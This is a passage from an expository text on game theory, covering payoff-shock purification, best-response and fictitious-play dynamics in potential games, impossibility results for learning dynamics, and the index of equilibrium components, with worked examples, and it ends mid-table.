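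A deficient equilibrium can still be the limit of equilibria of games with small private payoff shocks. The game in which Cleo may join matching pennies has only one equilibrium, so the equilibria of the versions with shocks must converge to it as the shocks vanish, whatever the shocks are.

### Shocks in sequential games

Where the shocks occur matters when players move in turn. In the entry game, the entrant can stay out, or enter and gain 1 if the incumbent yields and lose 1 if it fights. Harsanyi's model adds a separate shock to every cell of the payoff table, so the incumbent slightly prefers one of its two plans even when the entrant stays out. If the shocks favour the plan to fight 3/4 of the time, the entrant expects to lose 1/2 by entering and stays out. One point on the line of deficient equilibria therefore survives, and the distribution of the shocks determines which one.

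Planning to fight is weakly dominated, but it can be part of an equilibrium because the entrant never enters. The shocks that support it are odd because they make the incumbent care about a plan it never carries out. *Extensive Games with Randomly Disturbed Payoffs* (Bhaskar and Stinchcombe, 2024) attaches the shocks to the endings of the game instead. Staying out leads to a single ending, so the incumbent's two plans still give it the same payoff when the entrant stays out. But the shocks can be large, with a probability that goes to zero, so the entrant occasionally enters. The incumbent must then choose between payoffs of 1 and $-1$, plus small shocks, and almost always yields. This makes entering attractive and eliminates the equilibria in which the entrant stays out.

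Bhaskar and Stinchcombe call a combination of strategies purifiable if some sequence of shocks that shrink to zero leads to it, and strongly purifiable if every such sequence does. The corner at café B is purifiable but not strongly purifiable. They consider games in which players observe all earlier moves and no payoffs tie. If nobody moves more than once along any path, the solution found by reasoning backwards from the end is strongly purifiable, and no other combination is purifiable.

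This changes when a player moves more than once, as in the centipede game, where two players take turns to stop or continue and each would rather stop now than let the other stop next. Under backward induction, player 1 stops at once. If player 1 continues instead, player 2 must infer which rare shock caused this. The shock may make the last ending very attractive to player 1, who would then continue again. Player 2 therefore cannot rely on player 1 to stop next time, however small and independent the shocks usually are. Some purifiable equilibria of such games prescribe play that is not optimal after an unexpected move, and the backward induction solution is no longer strongly purifiable. Every purifiable equilibrium still leads to the same outcome as backward induction. If a player's shocks also have the same distribution at every ending, which Bhaskar and Stinchcombe call symmetric purification,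 only the backward induction solution remains.

They also apply symmetric purification to signalling games, in which one player has private information and acts first. In the beer-quiche game, a person who is either strong or weak chooses a breakfast, and an onlooker then decides whether to pick a fight. Both types choose beer in one equilibrium and quiche in another, but only the beer equilibrium is symmetrically purifiable. Symmetric purification is neither stronger nor weaker than D1, a standard criterion that attributes an unexpected signal to the type most willing to send it, and it cannot justify forward induction, which interprets a surprising move as part of a sensible plan. Payoff shocks therefore support some of the usual arguments against implausible equilibria, but not all.

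### Games that continue over time

Doraszelski and Escobar study dynamic stochastic games in which each player receives a private payoff shock every period, independent across periods and players. They prove that every regular Markov perfect equilibrium of the original game is the limit of equilibria of the games with shocks as the shocks vanish. Conversely, if the equilibrium probabilities in the games with shocks converge as the shocks vanish, the limit is an equilibrium of the original game. Almost all dynamic stochastic games have only regular Markov perfect equilibria, so purification usually works when players respond only to the current state.

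The failures come from strategies that respond to irrelevant parts of the past. In a 1998 example by V. Bhaskar, people live for two periods, and each young person can give one of their two units of consumption to an old person. Each sees only whether the previous young person gave. Everyone would be better off if all gave, and a mixed equilibrium achieves this. Each young person gives if the previous one gave, and otherwise randomises. The risk of receiving nothing in old age after not giving is just enough to keep people giving.

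The original equilibrium requires indifferent young people to base their choice on whether the previous person gave. A small private pleasure or displeasure from giving removes that indifference. The previous person's action affects neither the young person's cost of giving nor the next generation's response, because the next generation doesn't observe it. The gain from giving is therefore the same whether or not the previous person gave, and so is the young person's choice, except with probability zero. Giving then has no effect on whether someone receives anything in old age, so when these private shocks are small, giving stops.

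The same problem affects belief-free equilibria of the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting whatever the other player's past moves were. Doraszelski and Escobar report that Bhaskar, George Mailath and Stephen Morris found a continuum of these equilibria, none purifiable when strategies depend only on the last period. But the equilibrium in which both players cooperate with a fixed probability until somebody defects is regular, so it is purifiable.

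Some recent work on communication games also constructs equilibria in which a player's strategy depends on private information that affects nobody's payoff. Barton (2026), in *(Ab)using Indifference*, shows that this cannot happen in communication games or repeated games when preferences are slightly private.

### Are the shocks plausible?

People plausibly have small preferences that a payoff table leaves out, but it is a stronger assumption that these preferences are independent. If players instead receive noisy observations of the same underlying payoffs, their information is correlated. For example, if two friends both see rain over café A, their moods are not independent. Van Damme notes that with such correlated information, even some strict equilibria can fail to be limits of equilibria of the noisy games.

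The incentives are also weak. Shocks turn indifference into a strict preference, but one no stronger than the shocks. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a friend who picks the wrong café for their mood loses only about 0.06 on average.

Reny and Robson's *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria* offers a different source of private information. Each player in a two-person game privately assigns some probability to the opponent finding out their mixed strategy. In matching pennies, a player who fears this has a good reason to choose heads and tails with equal probability, since the opponent could exploit any other odds. They show that in almost all two-player games, equilibria of this modified game can approximate any regular equilibrium. This revives the older idea that players randomise to conceal their intentions, and combines it with Harsanyi's idea that mixing reflects what opponents don't know.

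Neither account explains how players come to expect the right odds. In the coordination game with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, Ann goes to A with probability 0.321 if she expects Ben to go there with the same probability. If she put his probability at 0.331, hers would rise to 0.465, and if Ben then learned of her new probability, he would always go to A.

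## How does regularity simplify the study of learning in games?

Players might come to expect the right odds by learning from play. Under fictitious play, a rule George Brown proposed in 1951, players repeat a game, count what the others have chosen so far and play a best reply to those frequencies. Best-response dynamics is a continuous version. Each player's mixed strategy $x_i$ drifts towards a current best reply $b_i$:

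$$\dot x_i = b_i - x_i.$$

A player's strategy $x_i$ can stay constant only if it is itself a best reply, so the rest points are exactly the Nash equilibria. This rule is a continuous version of fictitious play. After $n$ rounds of fictitious play, one more observation changes the frequencies by about $1/n$, so $n$ rounds correspond to roughly $\ln n$ units of continuous time.

In a potential game, each player's drift raises the potential $U$, because $U$ is linear in that player's own probabilities:

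$$\dot U = \sum_i \big[U(b_i, x_{-i}) - U(x)\big] \ge 0.$$

The sum is zero only at an equilibrium, so play approaches the set of equilibria. However, play may stop at a mixed equilibrium, which is a saddle point of the potential. Several paths may also begin at the same starting point, and no bound on the speed of convergence holds for all of them.

### The coordination game from every start

All three problems appear in the coordination game where meeting at café A gives each friend a payoff of 2 and meeting at B gives each a payoff of 1. Let $p$ and $q$ again be the probabilities that Ann and Ben go to A. Ann drifts towards A when $q > 1/3$ and towards B when $q < 1/3$, and Ben responds to $p$ in the same way. Both friends therefore drift to A if both probabilities start above 1/3, and to B if both start below 1/3.

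Suppose instead that $p < 1/3 < q$. Ann moves towards A and Ben towards B, so the point $(p,q)$ moves straight towards $(1,0)$. If $p$ rises past 1/3 before $q$ falls to it, Ben starts moving towards A and both end at A. If $q$ falls past 1/3 first, Ann starts moving towards B and both end at B. They reach 1/3 together only if the starting point lies on the line through $(1/3,1/3)$ and $(1,0)$, which is $p + 2q = 1$. For example, starting from $p = 0$, $q = 0.5$, the friends reach the mixed equilibrium after $\ln 1.5 \approx 0.41$ units of time. With $q = 0.51$ they end at A, and with $q = 0.49$ they end at B.

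Play that starts with $q < 1/3 < p$ reaches the mixed equilibrium only if it starts on the mirror line, $2p + q = 1$. The two segments divide the square of possible starting points into a part that leads to A, with 5/6 of the area, and a part that leads to B, with 1/6.

At the mixed equilibrium every strategy is a best reply, so the friends can stay there for any length of time and then leave for A or B. Each starting point on the two segments therefore has infinitely many solutions, and no single bound on the time to convergence holds for all of them.

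### What the first two derivatives describe

The first derivatives of the potential determine the dynamics near a pure regular equilibrium $x^*$. At $x^*$, the potential has a negative derivative in the direction of every unused strategy, and these derivatives remain negative nearby. Each player's only best reply near $x^*$ is therefore the equilibrium strategy, so the dynamics become $\dot x = x^* - x$, and the distance to the equilibrium shrinks in proportion to $e^{-t}$.

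At a regular equilibrium in which every strategy is in use, the first derivatives of the potential are zero, so the Hessian determines how the potential behaves near the equilibrium. Let $e$ be the distance from the equilibrium. By Taylor's theorem, the potential differs from its equilibrium value by at most a constant multiple of $e^2$. Because the Hessian is nonsingular, the slope of the potential is at least a positive constant multiple of $e$. The rate at which the players' drift raises the potential is also at least a positive constant multiple of $e$.

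On the segment $p = 1/3 - 2d$, $q = 1/3 + d$, for example, the potential is $6d^2$ below its equilibrium value and rises at rate $4d + 12d^2$. At $d = 0.01$ the gap is 0.0006 and the rate is about 0.04, so the path reaches the equilibrium after about 0.03 units of time. In general, a converging path takes at most a constant times $e$ to go from distance $e$ to distance $e/2$. These times have a finite sum as the distance keeps halving, so a path that converges to such an equilibrium reaches it in finite time.

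At a deficient equilibrium these two derivatives may both be zero. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and all get 1 if the number of heads is odd and $-1$ if it is even. If their probabilities of heads are $\tfrac12 + x$, $\tfrac12 + y$ and $\tfrac12 + z$, the potential is $8xyz$. At the equilibrium $x = y = z = 0$ the gradient and the Hessian are both zero, so the second-order approximation of the potential is constant and gives no player a reason to move. The direction of play near the equilibrium depends entirely on the cubic term.

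### Almost every start leads to a pure equilibrium

Swenson, Murray and Kar (2017), in *On Best-Response Dynamics in Potential Games*, proved that in every regular potential game, as in the coordination game, best-response dynamics converge to a pure equilibrium from all starting points except a set of measure zero. The path from each of these points is unique, and convergence is exponential. Almost all potential games are regular, so this behavior is typical.

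The proof combines arrival in finite time with a limit on how fast the dynamics can compress volume. Away from the indifference surfaces, where some player is indifferent between two strategies, each probability contributes $-1$ to the divergence of the field $b - x$. In the coordination game, a region of starting points with area $a$ therefore shrinks to area $a\,e^{-2t}$ by time $t$. (Swenson and colleagues give the rate as 1 for games of every size, but the proof requires only a finite rate.) The field jumps at an indifference surface, but the jump is parallel to the surface, so it does not squeeze volume onto it. For instance, Ann's direction changes at the line $q = 1/3$, but only in $p$, which varies along that line.

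Paths enter a small disc around the mixed equilibrium at a limited speed, so the area that enters per unit of time is at most a fixed multiple of the disc's radius. Tracing these paths backwards for a time $T$ enlarges the area by at most a factor of $e^{2T}$. The resulting bound on the area goes to zero as the disc shrinks, so the starting points that reach the equilibrium by time $T$ have zero area. The same argument works in larger games because at least two players mix in every regular mixed equilibrium.

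Unused strategies need extra care because their probabilities shrink like $e^{-t}$ and never reach zero. In the version where Ann can also stay at home, let $h$ be the probability that she does, and suppose it starts above zero. The mixed equilibrium has $h = 0$, so a path cannot reach it in finite time. But the path can reach the curve $q = 1/3$, $p = (1-h)/3$, on which both friends are indifferent between the cafés, and then move along it. Swenson and colleagues show that the set of starting points that lead to such a curve also has measure zero. They need the first-order condition because $h$ might not shrink if staying at home were also a best reply.

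Their statements about unique paths and exponential rates omit the word "regular", but the proofs assume regularity, and uniqueness can fail without it. Suppose Ben gets the same payoff whether he walks to café B or takes the bus. Whenever B is his best choice, any mix of walking and taking the bus is a best reply. Each starting point that leads the friends to B then has infinitely many solutions, and most of them end with Ben mixing the two.

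A regular game can also converge very slowly. Suppose Ann and Ben always receive the same payoff:

| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 1 | 0 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | $1+\varepsilon$ | $-1$ |

Ben always prefers Left, so Bottom and Left is the only equilibrium, and it is strict. But Ann prefers Bottom only once Ben's probability of Right is below $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. If Ben starts at Right, Ann drifts towards Top for 4.6 units of time when $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and for 6.9 when $\varepsilon = 0.001$, or about 100 and 1,000 rounds of fictitious play. The distance to equilibrium still eventually falls like $c\,e^{-t}$, but $c$ is roughly $1/\varepsilon$. Swenson and colleagues note that $c$ can grow without bound as a game approaches the irregular games, and they leave to future work a uniform bound for games at a given distance from the irregular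 ones.

### Does fictitious play avoid mixed equilibria?

Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley proved in the 1990s that fictitious play approaches the set of equilibria in potential games, and showed that it can converge to an equilibrium that uses every strategy. According to Swenson and colleagues, Monderer and Shapley conjectured that such cases are exceptional and that fictitious play always converges to a pure equilibrium in generic two-player potential games. The theorem on best-response dynamics settles the continuous-time version for almost all potential games with any number of players. It holds for almost all starting points, and the two segments in the coordination game show that it cannot hold for all of them.

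Christopher Harris conjectured that continuous-time fictitious play converges exponentially in weighted potential games. Swenson and Kar (2017) proved this in *On the Exponential Rate of Convergence of Fictitious Play in Potential Games* for almost every starting point in almost every exact potential game. Their paper with Murray extends the result to every solution in regular weighted potential games, although $c$ then depends on how long the solution stays at a mixed equilibrium.

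When play happens in separate rounds, regularity alone does not guarantee the theorem's conclusion. Suppose meeting at either café gives a payoff of 1. This game is regular, with a mixed equilibrium at $p = q = 1/2$. Ann starts as if she had seen Ben at A 1.6 times and at B once, and Ben starts as if he had seen Ann at A once and at B 1.3 times. Ann goes to A and Ben to B. Ann has now seen Ben more often at B, and Ben has seen Ann more often at A, so they swap. The next round restores the original differences between the counts, so the friends keep swapping cafés and never meet. The frequency of each friend's visits to each café converges to 1/2, the mixed equilibrium.

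Slightly different starting counts lead to the same cycle, so the bad starts do not have measure zero. The steps are too large to land on the mixed equilibrium and jump from one side of it to the other. But if one café gives a slightly higher payoff, the balance between the counts shifts a little with each cycle, and the friends eventually meet there. So the conjecture could still hold for generic games, but "generic" has to exclude some regular games too.

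### Fictitious play with noise

In smooth fictitious play, players choose better replies more often but not always. With a noise level $\lambda > 0$, a player picks strategy $k$ with probability proportional to $e^{U_i(k)/\lambda}$, where $U_i(k)$ is the payoff that strategy $k$ earns against the frequencies so far. The rest points are no longer exact equilibria. In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, both friends have the same probability of going to A at each rest point:

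| Noise $\lambda$ | Probability of going to A |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.98 |
| 0.2 | 0.007, 0.27, 0.99995 |
| 0.1 | 0.00005, 0.31, nearly 1 |

Swenson and Poor (2019), in *Smooth Fictitious Play in N × 2 Potential Games*, use the fact that in a regular potential game, each equilibrium has exactly one such rest point near it once the noise is small. They then check the stability of each rest point. In this example the Jacobian of the smoothed dynamics is

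$$\begin{pmatrix} -1 & 3x(1-x)/\lambda \\ 3x(1-x)/\lambda & -1 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $x$ is the probability of going to A. At $\lambda = 0.1$ and $x = 0.31$ its eigenvalues are about 5.4 and $-7.4$, so play moves away from the mixed equilibrium. Near the pure equilibria $x(1-x)$ is almost zero and both eigenvalues are close to $-1$, so those points are stable.

For larger games, the block for the players who mix is a positive diagonal matrix times the Hessian, divided by $\lambda$, minus the identity. The Hessian has zeros on its diagonal and is nonsingular, so the product has a positive eigenvalue, and dividing by a small $\lambda$ makes it larger than 1. If the Hessian were singular, an eigenvalue of the product could shrink along with $\lambda$, and their ratio might equal 1, leaving stability undecided.

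Swenson and Poor conclude that in almost all potential games with two strategies per player, smooth fictitious play converges with probability 1 to a neighbourhood of a pure equilibrium, and that the neighbourhood shrinks with $\lambda$. The result holds from every starting point, because the randomness pushes play off any path that leads to a mixed equilibrium.

### Regular games that defeat simple learning rules

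Outside potential games, regularity does not guarantee that learning finds an equilibrium. For example, suppose three players each choose heads or tails. Player 2 wants to match player 1, player 3 wants to match player 2, and player 1 wants to differ from player 3. The only equilibrium, in which everyone chooses heads with probability 1/2, is regular.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved in 2003 that no smooth uncoupled rule makes every equilibrium in a family of games of this kind stable. A rule is uncoupled if each player's movement depends on everyone's current strategies but only on that player's own payoffs. *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026) restates the proof, and the argument applies to this game:

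1. Suppose player 1 chooses heads with probability 0.52 and the others with probability 1/2. This is the equilibrium of a nearby game in which only player 2's payoffs are slightly different.
2. Player 1 must stand still in that game. Player 1's own payoffs are the same in both games, so player 1 must also stand still here.
3. Player 1's speed therefore does not react to player 1's own probability. The same holds for the others, so the Jacobian of the learning rule has zeros on its diagonal.
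4. The eigenvalues add up to zero, so they cannot all have negative real parts, as the theorem's definition of stability requires.

Even where pure equilibria exist, they may be hard to find. *Game Connectivity and Adaptive Dynamics* (2023) proves that, for almost every size of game with three or more players, no simple uncoupled rule that depends only on current play reaches a pure equilibrium in every game that has one. With enough players, however, some such rule succeeds in all but an exponentially small fraction of these games.

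### A game that no dynamics can solve

Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2023), in *An impossibility theorem in game dynamics*, drop the restriction to uncoupled rules. They allow every continuous, deterministic rule that takes the current strategies to the next ones and stands still at all equilibria. Such a rule is Nash convergent if some continuous function $V$ falls strictly along every path outside the set of equilibria and is constant on each component of equilibria. Their counterexample is a game that Kohlberg and Mertens had studied:

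| | Ben plays 1 | Ben plays 2 | Ben plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays 1** | 1, 1 | 0, -1 | -1, 1 |
| **Ann plays 2** | -1, 0 | 0, 0 | -1, 0 |
| **Ann plays 3** | 1, -1 | 0, -1 | -2, -2 |

The game has six pure equilibria. With Ann's strategy first, they are (1,1), (1,3), (2,3), (2,2), (3,2) and (3,1). A line of equilibria joins each to the next, and the last to the first. All the equilibria lie on this closed loop, so none is isolated and none is regular.

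If a Nash convergent rule existed, it would carry the whole strategy space into a thin tube around the loop. The strategy space has no holes, so we can stretch a surface across the loop, like a soap film on a wire ring. The rule would carry this surface into the tube but leave the loop where it is, because every point on the loop is an equilibrium. The surface would then stretch across the loop while lying entirely inside the tube, which is impossible because the tube has a hole in the middle.

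Milionis and colleagues also show that every nondegenerate game has a Nash convergent rule. The rule moves straight towards one chosen equilibrium, at a speed proportional to the total amount the players could gain by deviating. That speed is zero at every equilibrium, and the distance to the chosen one serves as $V$. The construction needs only isolated equilibria, so it works in every regular game and in some irregular ones, such as the Solan game. It fails on the closed loop because a path can start next to one equilibrium and end at another, so $V$ would have to fall along the path and yet be equal at both ends.

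A further theorem covers a set of games with positive measure, which seems to contradict this, since almost all games are nondegenerate. It shows that in these games no rule can both stand still at every approximate equilibrium, where nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, and converge to the set of them. In games close enough to the one above, this set is still a thick ring, so the proof carries over. According to *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the ring persists in the original game up to about $\varepsilon = 0.09$ when payoffs run from 0 to 1, and fills in before 0.12. The nearby games still have rules that converge to exact equilibria. These rules pass through some approximate equilibria without stopping, which seems a minor fault.

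Neither theorem covers learning rules that use randomness. If players keep switching to random strategies until nobody can gain more than $\varepsilon$ by deviating, they always stop eventually, though it can take exponentially long.

### Is the obstacle computation?

Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) argue in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that the real obstacle is computing the next step. They point out that the impossibility theorem needs both a degenerate game and the condition that $V$ be constant on each component. Without that condition, moving straight towards a chosen equilibrium works in every game, including the game with the loop.

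But players who follow this rule need to know where the equilibrium is. If a fast algorithm could compute the direction of movement at any point, one query would give a line that contains an equilibrium. Biggar and colleagues show how to find an equilibrium on a given line in polynomial time, so the algorithm would solve every two-player game quickly. That would imply P = PPAD, which most computer scientists doubt.

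They also construct a rule under which each of several equilibria attracts some starting points. It uses the fact that nondegenerate games have an odd number of equilibria. The rule orders the $2k+1$ equilibria along some direction and puts a wall through each even-numbered one. Play on a wall moves toward that wall's equilibrium. Play between walls moves toward the odd-numbered equilibrium there, with a gradual change of direction near the walls. This rule is also hard to compute, because computing it would make it possible to decide whether a game has a unique equilibrium, which is NP-hard. If the equilibrium is unique, every step points straight at it, whereas if there are several, a step from a random point almost never points exactly at any of them.

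Biggar and colleagues conjecture that, unless P = PPAD, no convergent rule has steps that players can compute quickly in every game. The conjecture does not follow from the hardness of finding equilibria, since a rule with easy steps might need exponentially many of them. They also show that a proof based only on querying the rule at chosen points is unlikely to succeed. An opponent can answer every query with a tiny step of a standard, easily computed dynamic, and some convergent rule will still fit all the answers.

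## How can a deficient equilibrium be analysed when the Jacobian test fails?

A zero determinant shows only that an equilibrium is not regular. The mixed equilibrium of the Solan game disappears when a tiny bonus is added to the payoffs, while the equilibrium of matching pennies with Cleo moves with the payoffs almost like a regular one. To tell such cases apart, game theorists extend the index, which is $+1$ or $-1$ at a regular equilibrium, to every component of equilibria, whether a single point or a continuum.

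### The index of a component

Change the payoffs slightly so that the game becomes regular, find all the equilibria near the component, and add up their indices. The sum is the component's index. For games from earlier sections, this gives:

| Component | Nearby equilibria in regular games | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Both at B when only meeting at A pays | none, or two with indices $+1$ and $-1$ | 0 |
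| Top with any probability of Left up to 1/2 | none, or two with indices $+1$ and $-1$ | 0 |
| Solan game, mixed equilibrium | none, or two with indices $+1$ and $-1$ | 0 |
| Matching pennies with Cleo | one | $+1$ |
| The closed loop in Kohlberg and Mertens's game | all the equilibria of the nearby game | $+1$ |

The sum of the indices does not depend on which nearby game we choose. In the game where only meeting at A gives a payoff, consider the region around the corner at B where each friend goes to A with probability at most 1/2. On the edge of this region, one friend goes to A with probability exactly 1/2, and the other can gain at least 1/4 by always going to A. If every payoff changes by less than 1/8, that gain stays positive, so no equilibrium can cross the edge. Inside the region, equilibria appear and vanish only in groups whose indices sum to zero.

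A component with a nonzero index therefore survives every small payoff change. If the nearby game is regular, it must have at least one equilibrium near the component, because the indices of such equilibria sum to the component's index. If the nearby game is not regular, it is a limit of regular games that each have an equilibrium near the component, and a limit of those equilibria is an equilibrium of the nearby game. The indices of all the components in a game still sum to $+1$ (Pahl 2023, *Polytope-form games and index/degree theories for extensive-form games*), so every game has at least one component that survives, even if none of its equilibria is regular.

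Because the indices of all components sum to $+1$, the index of one component can also be found from the others. In the first entry game, the equilibrium where the entrant enters and the incumbent yields is strict, so it has index $+1$. The only other component is the line of equilibria on which the entrant stays out, so its index must be 0.

### Why perturbing the game is awkward

The definition gives a way to compute the index, but it can be hard to apply. Pahl points out that there is no general rule for how small the payoff change must be or for finding all the equilibria that appear.

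If we know a region around the component that has no other equilibria inside it or on its edge, we can bound how much payoffs can safely change. As in the café example, changes smaller than half the least gain available on the edge are safe. This bound can be tiny near a deficient equilibrium. If the region extends only 0.01 from the mixed equilibrium of the Solan game, the least gain on its edge is at most about 0.0002, so the bound is at most about 0.0001.

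The other difficulty is finding all the nearby equilibria. Someone who found only one of the two equilibria that replace the mixed equilibrium of the Solan game would conclude that the mixed equilibrium has index $+1$ or $-1$ instead of 0. If a small payoff change removes the equilibrium and leaves none nearby, its index is 0, but failing to find such a change does not show that the index is nonzero.

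Sequential games are harder to analyse because their payoff tables can be exponentially larger than their lists of endings. Pahl's 2023 paper gives formulas for the index that require changing only the payoffs at the endings.

### Computing the index with algebra

Pahl's 2026 paper gives a three-step method that leaves the payoffs unchanged. It applies to an isolated equilibrium in which every pure strategy is played with positive probability.

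**1. Move the equilibrium to the origin.** For the Solan game we have already done this, with $z$, $x$ and $y$ as the shifts in the three players' probabilities of $a$. After dividing by 4, the indifference equations are

$$x - y + xy = 0, \qquad y - z + yz = 0, \qquad z - x + zx = 0.$$

**2. Treat the equations as rules for simplifying power series.** A power series in $x$, $y$ and $z$ is a possibly infinite sum of terms such as $2$, $3x$ and $-yz$, and it need not converge. Two series count as equal if their difference is a sum of multiples of the three polynomials above. Let $Q$ be the set of power series under this rule. Its dimension is the largest number of linearly independent series in $Q$.

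The earlier elimination of $x$ and $y$ still works, because $z/(1-z)$ and $z/(1+z)$ can be written as power series. It leaves

$$\frac{3}{1-z^2}\,z^2 = 0.$$

The fraction has constant term 3 as a power series, so it has a power series inverse. Dividing by the fraction leaves $z^2 = 0$. Every power series therefore reduces to $c_0 + c_1 z$, so $1$ and $z$ form a basis of $Q$, which has dimension 2.

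**3. Subtract the part that cancels.** An ideal of $Q$ is a set of elements that stays closed when we add its members or multiply them by anything in $Q$. It is square-zero if the product of any two members is zero. If $I$ is a square-zero ideal of the largest possible dimension, then

$$|\text{index}| = \dim Q - 2\dim I.$$

In the Solan game, the multiples of $z$ form a square-zero ideal because $z^2 = 0$. $Q$ itself is not square-zero because $1 \times 1 = 1$. The largest square-zero ideal therefore has dimension 1, and the index is $2 - 2 = 0$.

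The formula comes from a theorem by Eisenbud and Levine (1977) on polynomial and other smooth maps. The simplest cases, with one equation in one unknown $w$, show how it works:

| Equation | Basis of $Q$ | Basis of $I$ | Size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $w = 0$ | $1$ | none | $1 - 0 = 1$ |
| $w^2 = 0$ | $1, w$ | $w$ | $2 - 2 = 0$ |
| $w^3 = 0$ | $1, w, w^2$ | $w^2$ | $3 - 2 = 1$ |
| $w^4 = 0$ | $1, w, w^2, w^3$ | $w^2, w^3$ | $4 - 4 = 0$ |

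The dimension of $Q$ is the number of solutions that merge at the equilibrium, including complex ones. Subtracting $2\dim I$ removes the solutions that cancel in the index.

This formula gives only the absolute value of the index. For the sign, Pahl uses a companion formula, also by Eisenbud and Levine. We first reverse the signs of the payoff gaps, as for a regular equilibrium. We then choose a linear function $\varphi$ on $Q$ that equals 1 at the Jacobian determinant, viewed as an element of $Q$, and form the matrix with entries $\varphi(ab)$, where $a$ and $b$ run through the basis. The index is the number of positive eigenvalues of this matrix minus the number of negative ones.

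In the Solan game, the determinant is $2(x+y+z) + 2xyz$, which reduces to $6z$ in $Q$ (the signs don't matter here, since the index is 0). We can therefore choose $\varphi(z) = 1/6$ and $\varphi(1) = 0$, which gives the matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1/6 \\ 1/6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Its eigenvalues are $1/6$ and $-1/6$, so the index is again 0.

The method requires $Q$ to be finite-dimensional, which can fail when complex solutions form a continuum through the equilibrium. For example, $(x^2+y^2)x = 0$ and $(x^2+y^2)y = 0$ have only one real solution, at the origin, but every complex pair with $x^2 + y^2 = 0$ is also a solution.

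Deleting unused strategies that are strictly worse than the ones in use leaves the index unchanged. Suppose player 1 can take an outside option with payoff $-1$ instead of playing the Solan game. Entering and then mixing equally gives a payoff of 0, so the option is strictly worse, and the index is still 0. But an unused best reply can affect the index, so we can't delete it. The method therefore doesn't work for Cleo's game, although the sum rule gives the index.

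### When the Jacobian loses one rank

The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows. A singular Jacobian has less than full rank, and in the mildest case its rank is one below full. Pahl proves that in this case an isolated equilibrium with every strategy in use has index $-1$, 0 or $+1$, and that the index is 0 exactly when some small payoff change removes the equilibrium.

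The reason is that all but one of the equations can then be solved for all but one of the unknowns, as in the Solan game, which leaves one equation in one unknown $w$. If this equation's lowest-order term is $cw^k$, then $Q$ has dimension $k$. As with the square and the cube earlier, a small shift can remove the solution when $k$ is even but not when $k$ is odd, so it is enough to check whether $k$ is even or odd.

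This result covers every isolated equilibrium that uses all strategies in games with three players and two strategies each. If the Jacobian's rank fell by two in such a game, one of its columns would be zero. The corresponding player's probability would then appear in the equations only in products with the other unknowns. With those unknowns held at zero, changing this probability would not violate any equation, so the equilibrium would lie on a line of equilibria.

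A singular Jacobian is therefore compatible with a nonzero index. Pahl's example, the three-player game mentioned earlier whose reduced equation starts with a cubic term, has $k = 3$. He obtains it with a method that Datta published in 2003 for turning polynomial equations into games. The difficulty is that an indifference equation can contain products of different players' probabilities but not powers of one probability. Datta's method avoids powers by adding unknowns. For example, the equation $w^3 = 0$ is equivalent to

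$$c_2 = w, \qquad c_1 = w c_2, \qquad w c_1 = 0.$$

Each equation is now linear in each unknown. After suitable shifts and rescaling, the unknowns become probabilities and the equations become indifference conditions.

### Every integer is an index

The index can be larger when more than one rank is missing. For example, the equations $u^2 - v^2 = 0$ and $2uv = 0$ are the real and imaginary parts of $(u + iv)^2 = 0$, and all their first derivatives are zero at the origin. A basis of $Q$ is $1, u, v, u^2$, because $v^2 = u^2$, $uv = 0$ and $u^3 = uv^2 = 0$. The square of $au + bv$ is $(a^2+b^2)u^2$, which is zero only when $a = b = 0$, so the largest square-zero ideal contains only the multiples of $u^2$. The index therefore has size $4 - 2 = 2$.

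Higher powers of $u + iv$ give larger indices, and powers of $u - iv$ give negative ones. Pahl uses Datta's method to turn these equations into games and proves that every integer is the index of some isolated, completely mixed equilibrium of a three-player game. An equilibrium with index 5, for example, has at least five equilibria near it in every nearby regular game.

In two-player games, an isolated equilibrium that uses every strategy is always regular, so its index is $+1$ or $-1$. But a continuum of equilibria can have any index, as Govindan, von Schemde and von Stengel showed in 2004. Hauk and Hurkens (1999), in *On Forward Induction and Evolutionary and Strategic Stability*, give an example with index $+2$. Ann can stay out and get 3, or enter a game with Ben:

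| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Centre | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 6, 6 | 2, 2 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann plays Middle** | 2, 2 | 6, 6 | 0, 0 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | 0, 0 | 7, 0 | 1, 1 |
| **Ann stays out** | 3, 0 | 3, 0 | 3, 0 |

In one equilibrium, Ann mixes equally over Top and Middle, and Ben mixes equally over Left and Centre. This equilibrium gives Ann a payoff of 4 and has index $-1$, like the mixed equilibrium of the coordination game. Ann stays out in all the other equilibria, which form a single component. That component must have index $+2$, because the indices of all components sum to $+1$.

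If Ben gets a small bonus $\varepsilon$ for playing Right when Ann stays out, the two nearby equilibria appear. In one, Ann stays out and Ben plays Right for certain. In the other, Ann plays Top and Middle, each with probability about $\varepsilon$, and Ben plays Left, Centre and Right with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. Both equilibria have index $+1$.

### A robust component with index zero

A nonzero index guarantees robustness, but an index of zero does not rule it out. Hauk and Hurkens showed this with another game of the same form, in which staying out gives both players 0:

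| | Ben plays Left | Ben plays Centre | Ben plays Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ann plays Top** | 5, 4 | -15, 0 | -11, 2 |
| **Ann plays Middle** | -23, 0 | -1, 8 | 3, 1 |
| **Ann plays Bottom** | -1, 2 | -21, -2 | 1, 3 |
| **Ann stays out** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Top and Left is a strict equilibrium with index $+1$. In every other equilibrium Ann stays out, so the component formed by these equilibria has index 0. In the café game, a component with index 0 disappeared after a tiny bonus, but this one remains after every small payoff change.

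The only payoff changes that matter are those to Ben's payoffs when Ann stays out, because these break his ties. If one of his strategies gets a small bonus $\varepsilon$, the following equilibria appear:

| Bonus for | Ben's probabilities of Left, Centre, Right | Index |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | $-1$ |
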